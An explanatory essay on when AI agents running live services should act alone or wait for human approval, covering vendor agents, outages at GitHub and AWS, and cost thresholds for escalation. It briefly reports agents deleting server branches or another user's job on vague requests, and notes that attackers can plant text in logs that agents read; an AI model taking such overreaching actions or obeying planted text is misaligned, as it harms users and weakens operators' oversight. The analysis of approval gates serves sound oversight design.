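# When AI in production operations should wait for a person: ambiguous signals, human review and unchecked decisions

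## How AI systems came to act on live services

Production operations is the work of keeping live computer systems running, such as a bank's payment service or a restaurant's booking page. Much of this work is incident response, in which engineers find out why something has broken or slowed down and fix it. Engineers have long used software to help, mostly monitoring tools that detect problems and scripts that carry out a fixed series of steps. In the 2020s they began to add large language models, the text-producing AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at first for modest tasks such as grouping related events or writing up an incident afterwards. Some of these AI systems now restart services and change settings themselves.

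A repair can itself cause harm. Restarting the wrong service, for example, can take a slow website offline. An organisation that lets an AI system make repairs therefore has to decide which ones the system may make alone and which must wait for a person. This decision is hardest when the evidence fits more than one explanation.

Here, an agent is a system that keeps track of a task over several steps, chooses which tools to use and carries out a plan, and it may stop for human approval. This is roughly the definition used in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 papers, standards and other records. (NetOps is short for network operations, and AIOps for AI for IT operations.) The survey attributes the demand for agents to a workload that has outgrown the teams responsible for it, as they have more tools to search and software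 that changes continuously.

### One fault, from alert to repair

Incident response has five stages: alert, triage, diagnosis, remedy and verification. Microsoft gives an example in its documentation for Azure SRE Agent, the operations agent for its Azure cloud platform. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with running live services. In the example, an alert arrives at 3:47 a.m. reporting high memory use on a web service named prod-api. An alert is an automatic message that a measurement has crossed a limit.

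The next step is triage, which means deciding how serious the fault is, whether someone is already working on it, and who should take it. In Microsoft's example, the agent only acknowledges the alert. AWS DevOps Agent, Amazon's equivalent product, does more. AWS explained at its release that it rates the severity of incoming tickets and links apparent duplicates to the main investigation, and that a linked ticket does not automatically get its own investigation. Triage changes nothing in the live service, but a wrongly linked ticket can leave a separate fault unexamined.

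The agent then looks for a cause, only reading information at this stage. It reads the measurements (memory use is at 94% and has risen for two hours), checks the deployment history (nobody has released a new version recently) and retrieves a note from an earlier incident, when a restart fixed the same symptom.

On that basis the agent proposes restarting the service as a remedy, meaning an action to end the fault or at least its effects. The proposal appears in the incident thread with the evidence and two buttons, Approve and Deny. So far the agent has not affected prod-api. It restarts the service when the engineer presses Approve, or immediately if the customer has set it to act without asking. The choice to restart is an execution decision, which means a choice to carry out an action that changes a live system, as distinct from reading, diagnosing or recommending.

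The incident ends with verification, in which the agent finds that memory has dropped to 42% and reports success. But a restart empties a program's memory whatever filled it, so the engineer can tell from the drop that the symptom has gone for now, but can learn almost nothing about the cause. If the cause is still there, the memory will fill again another night, and the agent will then find two past incidents, rather than one, in which a restart worked.

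Some remedies can be undone. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, can reverse a remedy or be the remedy itself. Bilal and colleagues describe a service that becomes slow after a routine release. Their agent retrieves the recent changes, runs a few queries meant to distinguish between possible explanations, and proposes switching the new feature off. The proposal then has to pass automatic policy checks, and the change goes first to a small part of the system (engineers call this a canary rollout), with preset conditions for reversing it. A restart can't be undone in this way, because it erases the program's memory and any evidence in it.

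The agent that diagnoses a fault can be separate from the system that changes the live service. AWS describes a setup in which its DevOps Agent finds the cause, a second AI tool, Kiro, edits the code or the infrastructure template, and a developer reviews the edit. When the developer accepts and merges it, a release pipeline (the chain of programs that puts new code into service) makes the change. The merge is therefore the execution decision, although to the developer it looks like any other code review.

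### What an agent adds to a script

Operators wanted self-repairing systems long before language models existed. Bilal and colleagues describe today's agents as a continuation of autonomic computing, Kephart and Chess's idea of systems that configure, repair and protect themselves. Today's agents differ from earlier systems in how they arrive at a remedy.

A script can contain any number of conditions, but someone has to write each one. An engineer therefore chooses the remedy in advance, and colleagues can review that choice before the script ever runs. Microsoft understates what scripts can do when it describes them as rigid and says they run the same action whatever the context. It says its own agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and more capacity in another. An agent chooses the remedy during the incident, based on evidence it selected itself.

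This is very useful when nobody foresaw the fault. AWS describes a case at Zenchef, a restaurant-software company, where customers hit a problem during a company hackathon and the monitoring showed nothing significant. The agent ruled out authentication, checked recent deployments and traced the problem to a wrong permission setting on a server. The responsible engineer received the findings, and the agent repaired nothing itself. The search took 20 to 30 minutes, while the company would have expected one to two hours by hand. The case is a customer story on a vendor's blog, so it does not show how often such searches go wrong.

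This flexibility also brings new ways to fail, which Bilal and colleagues say include wrong diagnoses, stale evidence and manipulation through the text that a model takes in. An agent that reads logs and tickets also reads anything an attacker has written in them. Because interpretation and execution now happen in the same loop, a misread dashboard or an unclear manual can lead to a change to a live service that no person has checked.

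### Reading, recommending and executing

Bilal and colleagues sort operations agents by the authority they hold, on a ladder whose rung *k* they write as

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

The first set contains the tools that only query, and the second contains the tools that can write, meaning change something. *G* stands for the gates, which are the approvals, policy checks and rollback rules that the agent cannot bypass. At the lowest level, an assistant only reads. Systems at the next level recommend queries, explanations and manual procedures, and those above them draft configuration changes and run safety checks on them. At the highest level, a controller continuously submits changes and verifies the results. The survey divides writing into proposing and executing, since a system may draft a change without having permission to apply it.

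The ladder measures permission, not the model's ability, so the same model could sit on the bottom rung at one company and the top rung at another. In practice, the boundary between levels of permission runs between individual commands of a single tool. On Azure, for example, `az webapp list` lists web applications, while `az webapp restart` interrupts one of them.

Bilal and colleagues find comparatively strong evidence for read-only assistants and for diagnosis that draws on operational tools, but much less complete evidence for systems that change configurations or carry out repairs. They also separate direct tests of language-model agents from evidence on older mechanisms. The distinction matters because a program that verifies network changes may justify a checkpoint without showing that any agent has used that checkpoint successfully. An operator who lets an agent carry out changes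 because it diagnoses well is therefore giving it the kind of authority that has been studied least.

### What Amazon's and Microsoft's agents do

By late 2026 both companies offered agents that could handle an incident from alert to repair. AWS DevOps Agent became generally available on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*, and at first it only investigated incidents and recommended fixes. It starts work when an alert or support ticket arrives and compares measurements with recent code changes. It then writes a plan that, according to AWS, includes steps to confirm the fix and revert it if necessary. AWS advertised resolution times up to 75% shorter and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. These figures come from customers and partners in the preview programme, and AWS published them without explaining how they were measured.

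On 25 August, the agent also gained the ability to make changes. AWS's *What's new* lists the feature as "directed actions", which are operations that an operator explicitly asks the agent to perform. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and each one needs an operator's approval.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested this feature within days on a demonstration system. Takayama first deleted a firewall rule, which cut an application off from its database. The agent investigated and produced a plan, but the plan called for an action that AWS does not support, so the repair stopped. In a second scenario, a fault in a network route, the agent asked for approval. Once Takayama gave it, the route appeared and the application recovered. Takayama had planted a known cause in each scenario, so the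 test shows that the agent can carry a plan through to a repair, but not how it behaves when the diagnosis is doubtful.

AWS announced a successor, AWS Ops Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), an automatically generated news item, describes a product that reviews changes before release and helps investigate and resolve faults. It gives no detail on approvals, so it leaves unclear whether the August rule applies to the new product.

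Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only access, but a customer can give it permission to run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool, except deletions and anything that touches the store of passwords and keys. The customer also chooses whether the agent asks before acting. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, asking first suits production systems and critical infrastructure, while in autonomous mode the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Customers can therefore remove human approval by changing a setting, so whether some cases still require it is a practical question.

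### The argument for making the system wait

The argument for keeping a person involved when the evidence is doubtful has four premises. Below, "signal" means any evidence about a system's state, such as an alert, a log line or a user's complaint.

1. Some signals leave open explanations that call for different actions.
2. In such cases a wrong action costs more than waiting.
3. Operators cannot rely on the AI system to notice the ambiguity or to resolve it.
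4. A person who receives the case for review would look at it, and would do better than the system.

In such cases, therefore, the system should be barred from executing and should escalate, which means passing the decision to a person.

The first premise is only that ambiguous signals exist, which makes it hard to refute but also rather weak. For example, high memory use can come from a leak in the program, which calls for a restart, or from a surge of users, which calls for more capacity. A restart during a surge takes capacity away. But the ambiguity does no harm if both explanations call for the same first step, or if one more quick query, here perhaps a count of incoming requests, would separate them. If that held for nearly every fault, the premise would be true but would hardly matter. It would also be a problem if most alerts were ambiguous, because a rule to escalate all of them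 would come close to switching the agent off.

The second premise, that a wrong action does more harm than waiting, doesn't hold when the action is easy to undo. It can also fail when delay is harmful, as when a disk is about to fill or a failure is spreading from one service to the next. The premise also makes the wrong comparison. The choice is between waiting and an action that is probably right, since nobody knowingly chooses a wrong one. The likelihood that the action is right therefore matters as much as how bad a mistake would be.

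A system that stopped on its own when it was likely to be wrong, or that kept collecting evidence until only one explanation was left, would disprove the third premise. The premise also constrains the conclusion. If the system cannot detect ambiguity, an instruction to escalate ambiguous cases is no use, because the system will not classify them as ambiguous. The bar would have to be a hard one, which something outside the model enforces however confident the model is. Its trigger would have to be something that other software can detect without the model's help, such as the kind of action the agent has requested.

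The fourth premise combines two claims: that a person reviews the action, and that the review improves the decision. Either can be false on its own. The reviewer may press Approve without reading, or may not be there. Microsoft introduces its example as an incident that the agent handles "while you sleep", but a few lines later "you" approve the restart. A reviewer who reads everything may still decide no better than the agent, which is quite possible at 3:47 in the morning with only the agent's recommendation and three lines of evidence it selected. Either way, the service waits for an answer, the log records a human approval, and the restart goes ahead as it would have without one.

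## What makes an operational signal ambiguous

A signal is ambiguous, in the sense the first premise requires, only when its possible explanations call for different actions. Suppose one of twenty web servers starts returning errors, and the cause could be a failing disk, a damaged configuration file or an overheating processor. In all three cases an engineer would take the server out of service and let the other nineteen carry the traffic, so the alert is not ambiguous even though its cause is still unknown.

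In symbols, let $H(s)$ be the set of explanations that remain plausible after a signal $s$. For each explanation $h$, let $A(h)$ be the changes to the live system that the agent could make and that would be acceptable if $h$ were true. The signal is ambiguous when no change is acceptable under every explanation:

$$\bigcap_{h \in H(s)} A(h) = \varnothing$$

Waiting and collecting more evidence do not belong to $A(h)$, because they are the alternatives to making a change.

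On this definition, ambiguity depends partly on what the agent can do. High memory use, for example, may come from a leak or from a surge of users. Adding capacity would handle a surge, and it would also keep a leaking program running for longer, perhaps until morning. If the operator finds that acceptable, an agent that can add capacity has a step that suits both explanations, so the alert is no longer ambiguous for it. The alert is still ambiguous for an agent that can only restart the service. An operator can therefore remove some ambiguity by giving the agent more options, without improving the evidence.

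An agent can also ignore explanations that make no difference to its choice. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two actions should not depend on circumstances in which both have the same result. An agent choosing between a restart and extra capacity can ignore any explanation under which the two work equally well, however likely it is. A quick query, such as a count of incoming requests, can remove other explanations from $H(s)$. Ambiguity is a reason to involve a person only if it remains after the agent has run the queries it has time for.

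### Noise, missing data, low confidence and vague instructions

Noise is random variation in a measurement. Processor use on a healthy server, for example, may jump above an alert limit for ten seconds and then drop back. More readings distinguish a chance spike from a real change, because the spike disappears in the average and the change stays. But they may not reveal the cause of an ambiguous signal, such as memory use that rises hour after hour, which can come from either a memory leak or a growing number of users.

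Missing data is an ambiguous signal because a check that never finished doesn't show whether the server is working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an example from the company's October 2025 outage. A management program had to complete a check on each physical server every few minutes to keep its claim on that server, and the checks relied on DynamoDB, an AWS database service that had failed. Programs already running on the servers carried on normally, but the checks could not finish, and the manager's claims expired one after another. The manager could not use a server without a current claim, so when DynamoDB came back, AWS at first turned down requests for new virtual servers, citing insufficient capacity.

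Low confidence is a property of the model, so it can occur even when the evidence is clear. An agent may give its diagnosis a low score because a log has an unfamiliar format, although one line in the log reports a full disk. Another agent may be nearly certain of a memory leak because it retrieved a note about an earlier one, without checking the number of requests. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, separate uncertainty about an output, such as a diagnosis, from uncertainty about whether the information needed to proceed is complete. They warn that a score can be reused for a different purpose without the number changing. For example, a score for how well a diagnosis fits the log may end up as the reason for allowing a restart.

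When an instruction is vague, the state of the system may be clear but what the person wants is not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples, adapted from the AI company's internal log of agents' mistakes. In the first, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and it can exist on the user's machine, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In the second, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

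Anthropic would block both commands, for different reasons. The request to delete branches was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. In the other case, the agent had chosen the target job itself, and the job could have belonged to someone else. Looking up the job's owner could have reduced that doubt. No query would have shown which branches the user meant, but the agent could have asked the user.

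An ambiguous signal is harder to resolve than a vague instruction, which an agent can nearly always clarify by asking whoever wrote it. If an agent wakes an engineer over a memory alert, the engineer may know no more about the cause than the agent does. Escalating the signal helps only if the person can find out something that the agent cannot, or is better at judging what to risk.

### Known and unknown odds

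Ambiguous signals also differ in how much anyone knows about the odds. If an operator's records show that 150 of 200 similar memory alerts came from leaks and 50 from surges, the operator can put the chance of a leak at about three in four. Those records may no longer apply after the service is redesigned. If they don't, the operator can't defend any particular figure. The economist Frank Knight called the first kind of uncertainty measurable, or risk, and the second unmeasurable.

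Ellsberg showed with two urns that people treat the two differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A player wins money if a ball of the chosen colour comes out. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to choose. No estimate of the second urn's contents can justify this. If they prefer the first urn when betting on red, they must put the chance of red in the second urn below one half:

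$$P(\text{red}) < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{black}) < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{yet} \qquad P(\text{red}) + P(\text{black}) = 1$$

Ellsberg concluded that in highly ambiguous situations, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

Ellsberg uses "ambiguity" to describe situations where the odds are unknown. An operational signal can also be ambiguous when the odds are known. If there is a three-in-four chance that a leak caused the signal, there is still a one-in-four chance that the cause was a surge, which a restart would make worse.

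Not everyone accepts Knight's distinction. Ellsberg quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought Knight's uncertainties had surprisingly many of the properties of ordinary probabilities. Savage's approach allows an observer to work out a rational person's probabilities from the bets that person will accept. An agent can always produce a number, but an operator can check it only if there are records to compare it with, such as 200 past incidents. Even the records can be wrong, since a surge that happened to end during a restart may be recorded as a leak that the restart fixed.

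### Stopped or slow

When a remote machine stops answering, it may have crashed, it may be running slowly, or the network may be delaying its messages. These cases look the same from another machine, but the right response depends on which one it is. A crashed machine needs to be replaced, while replacing a slow one can leave two machines acting as the one in charge.

Slow machines are a problem in practice. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) draws on 101 cases in which engineers and operators reported hardware that kept working but far below its expected speed, including processors that ran at half speed for lack of power. Such reports can show that the fault happens, but not how often.

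The same difficulty lies behind a well-known theorem about consensus, the problem of getting several computers to agree. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of processes (running programs) that must agree on a single yes-or-no value by exchanging messages. Every message arrives eventually, but it may take arbitrarily long. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time limits, and they have no other way to tell whether a process has stopped or is just running very slowly. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop.

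Fischer and colleagues first show that the group can start in a state from which both values are still possible. If the outcome then depended on the next step of one process, P, the others would have to be able to decide without P, because it might have crashed. But P might only be slow, and it could later take the step that leads to the opposite value. A procedure that never lets the processes disagree therefore cannot let the outcome depend on P in this way. Fischer and colleagues show that, as a result, messages can always arrive in an order that keeps both values possible forever.

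Real computers do have clocks, and Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result does not rule out practical solutions. The usual solution is a time limit: for example, the other machines treat a machine as failed after ten seconds of silence. That would be a sound inference if no message ever took longer than ten seconds. Without such a guarantee, the limit only determines when to stop waiting, and the silent machine may still be running. A longer limit makes it less likely that a working machine is replaced, but it also makes every real outage longer.

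### A 43-second break at GitHub

GitHub, which stores program code for millions of developers, had an outage of this kind on 21 October 2018. Each group of its databases had one primary server, which accepted all changes, and several replicas that copied them. When a primary failed, a program named Orchestrator promoted a replica to replace it, a step called failover. GitHub (2018) had described this arrangement four months earlier in *MySQL High Availability at GitHub*, reporting that it saw no premature failovers and that most failures interrupted service for 10 to 13 seconds in total.

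When a data centre loses contact with the others, its machines can still exchange messages among themselves but cannot tell which side has been cut off. GitHub dealt with this ambiguity by spreading Orchestrator over several sites so that no site had a majority, and allowing only a majority to order a failover.

According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), routine work on failing optical equipment at 22:52 UTC cut the main East Coast data centre off from the company's East Coast network hub for 43 seconds. The Orchestrator machines on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast formed a majority and moved the database primaries to the West Coast. They correctly identified which side had lost contact, but could not determine whether the break would last 43 seconds or a day. Whether a failover was worthwhile depended on how long the break would last.

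When the connection returned, GitHub's applications began writing to the new primaries. The old ones still held a few seconds of changes that had never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back. By the time its engineers were working out how to do so, the West Coast had accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes. Meanwhile, applications in the East could not work properly with the delay of sending most of their database requests across the country. GitHub chose to protect the data even though the repair would be slow, and service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

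In hindsight, waiting a minute before failover would probably have limited users' loss of service to less than a minute, but a rule requiring that wait would have lengthened every outage in which a primary really had failed. GitHub planned to stop Orchestrator from promoting primaries across regions, rather than make it better at distinguishing short breaks from long ones. It regarded failover within a region as generally safe. In the definition above, this change removes cross-region promotion from $A(h)$, because the merits of that action depended on how long the break would last, which nobody could measure in time.

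### When observers disagree

A machine can also appear healthy to one observer and broken to another. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines a gray failure as a case where at least one application that uses a system detects a problem while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. Many monitors rely on a heartbeat, a regular message that a program sends to show that it is running. If the part that sends heartbeats works but the part that answers requests is stuck, the monitor records a healthy system while users get errors.

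In one Azure incident, a storage server was short of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that distributed data among the servers. The program kept sending data until the server crashed and rebooted, which did nothing about the shortage. After several rounds of this, a failure detector classed the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. That put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way until the failure spread through the system. Each crash could plausibly have come from a passing fault that a reboot would clear or from a shortage that it would not fix, but the automation treated them all as ordinary crashes.

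Gray failure is a problem for any rule about ambiguous signals. An engineer who sees both a healthy heartbeat and users' complaints can recognise that something is unclear. An agent that receives only the heartbeat has a clear but wrong signal, so an instruction to stop when the evidence is ambiguous would not stop it.

Huang and colleagues wrote, based on their own experience with production systems, that gray failure was behind most cloud incidents, but they gave no count. Li and Huang (2024), in a conference talk also titled *Gray Failure*, still attributed the major breakdowns in cloud services to such subtle faults.

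### Working capacity removed at AWS

A monitor can also make the opposite error and report a fault where there is none. This happened on 20 October 2025, during the AWS outage that began with the DynamoDB failure at 11:48 the night before (all times are Pacific). AWS's Network Load Balancer distributes incoming traffic among servers, and a separate system checks the equipment and removes whatever fails. By 5:30 a.m. AWS could start new virtual servers again, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. The checking system brought new servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. AWS reported that some checks then failed even though the equipment being checked was healthy.

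The check results alternated between failure and success, so the checking system kept removing equipment and putting it back. The extra work overloaded the system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover away from whole availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region. Customers whose remaining servers could not carry the load got connection errors.

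AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought all the healthy equipment back into service and ended the errors. They switched the failover back on at 2:09 p.m.

A failed check was ambiguous here because it could mean either a broken server, which should come out of service, or a working one with late network settings, which should stay. Removing one doubtful server out of twenty does little harm either way, which is why the example at the start of this section was not ambiguous. Removing many at once can do more damage than the suspected fault. AWS announced it was adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover. A suitable limit keeps removals small enough to be acceptable whether or not the servers are broken.

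The alternating results suggested that the servers were not dead, since a dead server does not usually recover at the next check and then fail again. More evidence could therefore have settled the question at AWS, and eventually did, but only after the automation had removed working capacity. At GitHub, the unknown was how long the break would last, and no measurement taken during those 43 seconds would have shown this.

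### Whether better monitoring would solve the problem

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that these companies needed better monitoring, and that with enough of it an agent would rarely have to wait for anyone. In the Azure storage incident, the computing service recorded a rise in storage errors before the storage service detected anything, so useful evidence existed outside the service that needed it. *Harnessing System Observability for Modeling and Detecting Gray Failures*, a talk abstract, presents Panorama, a system that detects such faults using observations already available within a large system. Huang and colleagues also recommend monitoring several measures of health instead of a single heartbeat, and sending test messages that imitate what applications do. A language-model agent could use more evidence than the fixed rules at GitHub and AWS, because it can also read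 maintenance notices and users' complaints.

Even so, Huang and colleagues expect differences between observers to persist "to a certain extent". A cloud provider cannot track how every customer uses its systems, and the modular design of large systems hides the internals of components from the applications that depend on them. Extra tests add load to a system that may already be performing poorly. An agent that acts on earlier and fainter signs of trouble will also act on more false alarms, since most minor faults never get worse.

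Monitoring is also limited to measuring what has already happened. The technicians working on GitHub's optical equipment may have had a good idea of how long the break would last, but a typical failover would have finished before anyone could ask them.

Database engineers plan for the possibility of mistaking a slow machine for a stopped one. Slides from a talk on database failover, published by the computing association USENIX (2019), list failure detection and "fencing" as separate tasks. Fencing cuts off the old primary so that it cannot accept changes, whether or not it is still running. A slow machine that is mistaken for a stopped one can then do much less harm. GitHub was still working on a version of fencing in June 2018, and warned that avoiding two active primaries altogether would be very expensive.

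Better monitoring and safeguards like fencing would reduce the number of ambiguous signals, but neither Huang and colleagues nor the two companies estimate how many would remain. An operator could find out for its own service by reviewing past incidents and counting those in which at least two explanations were still open when someone first acted, and no available action suited all of them.

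## Calculating whether to act, investigate or wait for a person

Whether the agent should act or ask a person depends on how likely the action is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and work asking would take. A 2% chance of losing $500,000 is worth a phone call to an engineer, but a 2% chance of losing $500 probably isn't. The second premise of the argument for waiting, that a wrong action does more harm than a delay, is therefore not enough to decide what the agent should do.

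### The break-even point

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out this trade-off for a simple case. An agent has a proposed answer that is right with probability $p$. If the agent passes the decision to a person, the person's time and effort cost $c_\ell$. If it acts and turns out to be wrong, the mistake costs $c_w$, which is larger than $c_\ell$. A correct action costs nothing. Asking therefore always costs $c_\ell$, and acting costs $(1-p)\,c_w$ on average. The agent should escalate when asking is cheaper:

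$$c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w \qquad\text{or, rearranged,}\qquad p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent makes this choice every time it runs a command, because it is also deciding not to ask.

In the memory alert example, past records gave a restart a three-in-four chance of being right. If waking an engineer costs $50, the agent should ask whenever a wrong restart would cost more than $200. Wrongly restarting a busy payment service would easily cost more than that, though wrongly restarting an internal test page might not.

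The rule is much older than AI agents. Chow (1957) was looking for the best possible design for a machine that reads printed characters, and assigned weights to its errors, its correct readings and its rejections, meaning the cases where it declines to answer. A later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the threshold in Chow's rule to a ratio of three costs:

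$$\frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c}$$

Here $w_r$ is the cost of rejecting, $w_e$ the cost of an error and $w_c$ the cost of a correct answer. If $w_c$ is zero, the ratio becomes $c_\ell / c_w$, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use.

To apply the rule, an operator only needs to know which side of the threshold $p$ falls on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, where the machine should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.8. Whether the chance is above 0.88 or above 0.96 makes no difference. This helps much less when the threshold is 99% than when it is 75%. At 99%, an agent that is right 980 times in 1,000 should ask and one that is right 995 times in 1,000 should act, but few operators have the records they would need to tell the two apart.

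DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent which overestimates its chance of being right by a fixed amount behaves as if the threshold for acting alone were lower by that amount. If the threshold is 75% and the agent is overconfident by ten percentage points, it acts alone even when its real chance of being right is 66%. If a mistake is four times as bad as asking, acting in that case is on average 1.36 times as bad as asking. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) credits Fumera and colleagues with showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain significant errors.

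DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make two further assumptions that suit their own tasks better than production operations. First, they define the correct answer as the person's preference, so the person is always right. That is reasonable when the task is to guess which of two films a user would rate more highly, but whether a database has failed doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks. Second, their cost of asking covers only the person's labour and leaves out any harm done while the agent waits. They acknowledge that real costs may be uncertain and depend on context.

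### A slow reviewer who misses mistakes

The following extension, which is not in their paper, removes both assumptions. Let $d$ be the cost of each minute that the service stays broken and $t$ the number of minutes until the reviewer answers. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer lets through. An approval gate, which holds the action until the reviewer allows it, then stops a wrong action with probability $(1-p)(1-m)$ and saves $c_w$ each time it does. It costs $c_\ell + d\,t$ every time, whether the action was right or wrong. The gate is worth having when

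$$(1-p)(1-m)\,c_w > c_\ell + d\,t$$

This leaves out the cost of good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Suppose an agent wants to repair a payment service that is losing $300 a minute. In this invented example, the repair is 98% likely to be right, and a wrong one would cost $500,000. A reviewer's answer takes 15 minutes to arrive, during which the business loses $4,500, and the reviewer's time costs $50, so review costs $4,550 in total. A reviewer who stops every wrong action saves $10,000 on average (2% of $500,000), so review is clearly worthwhile.

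Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the reviewer stops only that share of wrong actions, the gate still costs $4,550 but saves only $1,360, so the operator loses $3,190 on average each time the agent asks.

The table gives the same calculation with and without a penalty for delay. The last column shows how probable it must be that the action is right before the agent should go ahead without asking.

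| Reviewer | Cost of delay | Gate costs | Gate saves | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | None | $50 | $10,000 | 99.99% |
| Catches everything | $300 a minute for 15 minutes | $4,550 | $10,000 | 99.1% |
| Catches 13.6% | None | $50 | $1,360 | 99.93% |
| Catches 13.6% | $300 a minute for 15 minutes | $4,550 | $1,360 | 93.3% |

The second premise is therefore too weak to support the argument. A wrong repair here costs about 110 times as much as the wait, yet waiting for review can still lose money. A 15-minute wait is justified only if the reviewer catches at least 45.5% of wrong actions. With a perfect reviewer, the wait could last up to 33 minutes, but a reviewer who catches 13.6% would have to answer in under four and a half minutes.

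These results depend heavily on the assumption that the agent has a 98% chance of being right. When a signal is ambiguous, that chance is usually lower. If it were 75%, as in the memory example, even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would save $17,000 on average, nearly four times the cost of the gate. The case for asking a person is therefore strongest when signals are ambiguous, provided that a mistake is very expensive and the reviewer catches at least some mistakes.

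The loss from delay matters as much as how good the reviewer is. A service that is down loses money every minute, but nothing is lost if the agent waits until morning to delete storage that nobody seems to be using. A gate on that deletion takes only the reviewer's time, so even a poor reviewer is worth having. The loss also doesn't always grow at a steady rate. If a disk will be full in 20 minutes, waiting for the first 19 does almost no harm, but waiting a few minutes more may bring down the service. An operator would then have to replace $d\,t$ with an estimate of the total loss from the wait.

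Refusing good actions would add another cost. Suppose the reviewer refuses one good repair in twenty, and each refusal keeps the payment service down for an extra hour, at a cost of $18,000. That adds $882 to the average cost of the gate. A reviewer who caught every mistake would still be worth the wait at that rate, but not if they refused half of all good repairs, which would add $8,820.

Approving an action also differs from taking over the decision. A reviewer at a gate can only let the agent's repair through or stop it. An engineer who takes over may choose another repair, and may get it wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold for this second arrangement, although the helper there is a stronger AI model and not a person. If the helper is right with probability $q$, handing over costs $\gamma$ (including the delay) and a wrong answer costs $L$, the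 agent should hand over at the end of its work when

$$p < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

For the payment service, suppose an engineer who takes over is right 99.5% of the time and needs the same 15 minutes. Handing over then costs $4,550 plus an average of $2,500 for the engineer's own mistakes, or $7,050 in total. If the agent acts alone, its mistakes cost $10,000 on average. With a gate and the reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes, the total is $13,190, because most mistakes still get through and the service is down for longer. If the engineer is right only 98% of the time, handing over has no advantage even if it is free.

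### What one more check is worth

The agent can often investigate before deciding. Suppose a primary database stops responding. Past incidents suggest a probability of 0.8 that it has failed; otherwise, the network has cut it off. The agent can switch to the database's copy. If the primary has failed, the switch causes one minute of disruption. If the primary is still running, both databases may accept changes, and sorting out the conflict takes a day, or 1,440 minutes. (GitHub's outage of October 2018 lasted slightly longer.) A check over a second network takes five minutes and shows for certain whether the primary is running. If it is, the agent leaves it alone and the connection comes back without further disruption.

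The expected disruption, in minutes, is

$$\text{promote at once:}\quad 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1440 = 288.8$$

$$\text{check first:}\quad 5 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 5.8$$

In eight of ten such incidents, checking first would typically increase the disruption the agent causes from one minute to six, and in the other two it would cut the disruption from a day to five minutes. An engineer reading the logs of those eight incidents afterwards would find that the check had only confirmed what everyone expected.

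Promoting at once is better only if the risk of a wrong promotion costs less than the five minutes:

$$(1-p) \times 1440 < 5 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 1 - \frac{5}{1440} \approx 99.7\%$$

This has the same form as the threshold for asking a person, but uses the five minutes the check takes instead of the person's time. An agent that is 95% sure the database is dead should still check.

Decision theorists call the benefit of such a check the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea, which they credit to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work of 1961, to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. They write $V(b)$ for the expected result of the best action under the agent's present beliefs $b$, and $V_{\text{post}}(b,q)$ for the expected result after an answer to question $q$, averaged over the possible answers. If asking costs $c$,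 the net value of the question is

$$V_{\text{post}}(b,q) - V(b) - c$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive net value. If promoting is the agent's best option without a check, checking the database has a net value of 288.8 − 0.8 − 5, or 283 minutes.

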